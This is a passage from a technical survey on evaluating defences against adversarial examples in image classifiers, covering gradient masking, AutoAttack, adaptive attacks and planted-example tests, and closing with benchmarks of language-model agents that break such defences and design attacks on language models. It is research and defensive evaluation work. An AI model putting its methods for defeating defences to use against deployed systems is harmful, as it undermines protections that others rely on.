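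Both SPSA and PGD also used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which may not suit these models. Kernel ridge regression, one of the methods in the study, learns by least squares, normally to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, the softmax turns a perfect output into a probability of only 0.23 for the correct class and 0.085 for each of the rest. The gradient then pushes equally towards all nine wrong classes. A loss that compares the correct class with only the closest wrong one might find more adversarial examples. Comparing SPSA with PGD cannot reveal this problem because both use the same loss.

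The study found masking only in the Laplacian random feature classifiers described earlier, where even this weak form of SPSA beat PGD by a wide margin. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Cauchy distribution these classifiers draw their frequencies from. A few frequencies are so high that even a finite-difference step of 0.001 averages out the ripples they cause. The Gaussian version also draws some high frequencies, but PGD seems to recover from them over many steps.

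Yadav and colleagues rightly warn readers not to take this family's high PGD scores at face value. For the other families, we can conclude only that the test found no masking by ripples this fine. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned on neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this is unlikely because they expect the loss surfaces to be smooth. However, the Laplacian kernel, the least smooth of those they studied, has a crease at every training image.

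### Measuring masking by degree

Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree, like overfitting, and that evaluators need a number for it instead of a checklist. A good measure would be quicker to compute than a strong attack and would allow comparisons between models.

The simplest candidate test for masking is the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack. For networks that Gomes considered sound, the two accuracies rise and fall together, and the gap is often between 6 and 13 points. It is 37 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 54 for the gradient-clipped model. However, it is also 43 points for an ordinary undefended ResNet-18, because FGSM's single large step is a poor attack on many networks. Calculating the gap also requires an AutoAttack result, and an evaluator who has that result already knows most of what the gap would show.

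Another candidate test for masking is the average length of the loss gradient. Gomes reasons that if a defence resists one-step attacks despite long gradients, its loss must rise and fall sharply near the image. Distillation masks a network's gradients by making them vanish, so an evaluator would have to treat both very long and very short gradients as suspicious.

Gomes also proposes measuring the cosine between the gradient at the image and the direction from the image to PGD's final point. A low value shows that this gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. The measure works well for the collapse of one-step training, where PGD finds the adversarial examples that FGSM misses. It is much less useful when PGD fails too, because PGD's result is its reference.

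Some designers now report local measurements of this kind to show that their defence does not mask gradients. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places a randomised set of small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. It reports that, on a vision transformer, the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, with a median length of 1.67. The slope predicted by the gradient differed from the measured slope by a median of only 0.005 to 0.008, and a plot of the loss around an image was smooth.

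The slope check looks reassuring only because the slopes themselves are tiny. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope along it of about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The error is as large as the slopes being measured, and predicting zero slope everywhere would have done about as well, so the result is not evidence that the gradients are informative. Part of the mismatch may come from BPDA, since Guesmi and Shafique compared the real loss with a gradient that treats the filters as the identity function.

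The other measurements also have a problem with scale, because they cover much shorter distances than the attacks. The largest step in the slope check moved a typical pixel value by about 0.007/255, while the attacks could move it by 4/255, about 600 times as far. The loss plot reached a Euclidean distance of 3/255 along each of two directions, and an attack that uses its full budget moves the image about 500 times that distance. Most loss surfaces look smooth over such short distances. The rippled line from the theory section would pass both checks, because its gradient is accurate over distances much shorter than a ripple.

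The attack results are more useful. Under PGD with EOT, DRIFT kept between 48% and 57% accuracy on four networks. AutoAttack with EOT lowered accuracy slightly, to 50.1% on a ResNet. Adding BPDA weakened the attack, as one might expect when the filters are already differentiable. Yet the paper's discussion highlights the resulting 60.2% accuracy under PGD on the ResNet.

On the ResNet, an attack computed on the classifier without its filters left 53.4% accuracy, slightly less than the 53.8% left by PGD with EOT, which takes the filters into account. This result should have prompted further tests. The first attack used variance tuning, which draws on gradients around the image. On the other three networks, PGD with EOT was stronger by 7 to 15 points.

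An attacker who averages the filters' gradients can still succeed when those gradients disagree. For example, if four filters give gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each. An attack that backpropagates through every filter at each step and runs for many more than 40 steps would better test the claim.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Checks on gradients cannot replace strong attacks, and designers of defences often run weak ones. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that everyone could run the same strong set of attacks without tuning them. The standard version runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

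| Component | Information used | Method |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradients | PGD with an automatic step size and the usual loss |
| APGD-T | Gradients | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
| FAB-T | Gradients | A search for the closest point on the border with each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Scores | Random search with square patches, up to 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and adds momentum. At set checkpoints, it measures how often recent steps raised the loss. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. Evaluators therefore don't have to choose the step size, which is the setting they most often choose badly.

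APGD-T uses a version of the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

−(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the three largest logits are 5, 0 and −1 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −5/6. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 0 and −100 but leaves the loss at −5/6, so scaling up the logits to saturate the softmax does not mask the gradient of this loss.

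Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case it reduced accuracy below the figure the designers had reported, often by more than 10 points. The result is better evidence about evaluations in general than the case reports are, because it comes from one fixed procedure rather than from attacks on hand-picked targets. Many of the defences were variants of adversarial training that lost a few points but kept most of their robustness.

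Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so the fourth, Square Attack, is the main safeguard against masking, though randomness in a defence can make it less effective. The software prints a warning if Square Attack breaks more than a few images that the gradient attacks could not, which automates the check for the second warning sign. Evaluators lose this safeguard if they leave out Square Attack. Yadav and colleagues, for example, describe one of their attacks as AutoAttack but used only APGD-CE.

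RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It does not accept defences whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimisation loop on each image. These exclusions closely match the three types of obfuscated gradient. They make the scores more trustworthy but leave the leaderboard with little information about purifiers and randomised defences. The best CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 had about 66% robust accuracy in 2020 and about 74% to 75% in 2024.

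### Adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

No fixed set of attacks can cover every defence, so Carlini and colleagues emphasise adaptive attacks most in their guidance. By 2020 many designers of defences were reporting attacks they called adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the designers had tried to follow that guidance.

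The designers' attacks were often needlessly complicated. Some added a term to the loss for each part of the defence, which made the loss hard to optimise. Others optimised a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to being misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues mostly found the component that provided the apparent robustness and aimed a simpler attack at it.

One defence, k-winners-take-all, switches off all but the most active neurons in each layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which neurons stay on, so the loss changes abruptly and its local gradient is almost useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from the loss at many noisy points around the image, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 50% to below 1%. With these function-value estimates, they found masking that ordinary PGD had missed. Other defences among the thirteen needed different changes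 to the attack, usually to its loss, and they conclude that no single attack would have been enough for all of them.

The lesson is hard to apply, because it depends on the evaluator's skill. Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to automate part of the work by examining the attack while it runs. They proposed six indicators:

- The gradient is missing or zero.
- The model's prediction for the same image changes from one run to the next.
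- The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not adversarial.
- The loss is still improving when the attack stops.
- The attack fools the stand-in model used to compute gradients but not the real one.
- The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation.

Each indicator has a corresponding fix. If the loss is still improving, the evaluator runs more steps. If predictions vary, the evaluator uses EOT. If the attack finds an adversarial image but later discards it, the evaluator changes the attack to keep the best image found. These faults lie as much in the attack's code as in the defence, and the five signs published in 2018 could easily miss them. The indicators are less informative about an attack that settles at a poor local maximum, because the gradient exists, the predictions are stable and the loss has stopped improving.

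### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, approached the problem from the other side. Nobody knows which images of a defended model have adversarial examples nearby, so a failed attack is ambiguous. They removed the ambiguity by changing the model so that every tested image has one. The test runs as follows for each image:

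1. Draw random points close to the image, and other points near the edge of the budget.
2. Run all of them through the defended network and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new two-class layer, trained to put the image and the close points in one class and at least one of the distant points in the other.
4. Run the attack on the altered network.

The distant points in the other class are adversarial examples within the budget, so an effective attack should find one for nearly every image. The test would be trivial if random sampling found them too easily, so the evaluator also measures how often random sampling succeeds. The rest of the defence stays in place, including anything that obscures the gradients.

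The designers' original attacks failed the test for eleven of thirteen published defences, while stronger attacks that had broken these defences passed it. The test is a much more direct check than comparing SPSA with PGD, because it measures how often an attack fails to find an adversarial example that is known to exist. It also exposed weaknesses in the very recent evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

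Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because an attack that passes may still be too weak for the real model. The planted examples may be easier to reach than natural ones, and replacing the last layer can remove a problem in that layer. For example, the masking in the hidden-space defence came from the size of its logits, so a new last layer with small logits would let PGD pass unless the evaluator rescaled them.

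### Language-model agents as attackers

All these audits required experts to study defences one at a time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do the work. The agents received a defence's code and 1,000 images and had to return altered images within the budget. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

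In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they assembled the benchmark. They narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 clearly distinct defences with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours of work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. Reproducing a published defence is evidently a large part of auditing it.

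The agents worked through four stages. For the best model in that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of real defences that survived each stage was:

| Stage | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a single function from image to prediction | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

The largest share of failures came before the agents began working on gradients. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code, which the agents struggled to convert. The agents also abandoned some correct versions of randomised defences because the outputs varied between runs. They broke none of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library, because they kept calling functions that it does not contain.

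Gradient masking caused most of the later losses. When a defence contained a step without a derivative, the agent had to invent a substitute, as in BPDA. In one case, the substitute gradient returned the sum of the input pixels. The agents never found a fix for gradients that existed but pointed the wrong way. Giving them the published paper that had broken the defence did not help much.

The four stages led the agents towards white-box attacks, which may have made the task harder than necessary. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free search alone breaks many defences. After completing the first stage, an agent could have run Square Attack or SPSA on up to 31 of the defences without making anything differentiable, though some defences would have resisted.

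The 37% also depends on the scoring rule, which counts an attack as a success if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its value on clean images. A sound defence with 90% clean accuracy and 60% true robust accuracy would never count as broken, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a success does not prove a defence worthless, because they may have run a simplified version or chosen poor settings.

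These results are for models from 2025, and agents have since begun to design attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents proposed, tested and revised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The attacks targeted language models, so the result does not show how many of the 51 image defences current agents could break. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating any defence.
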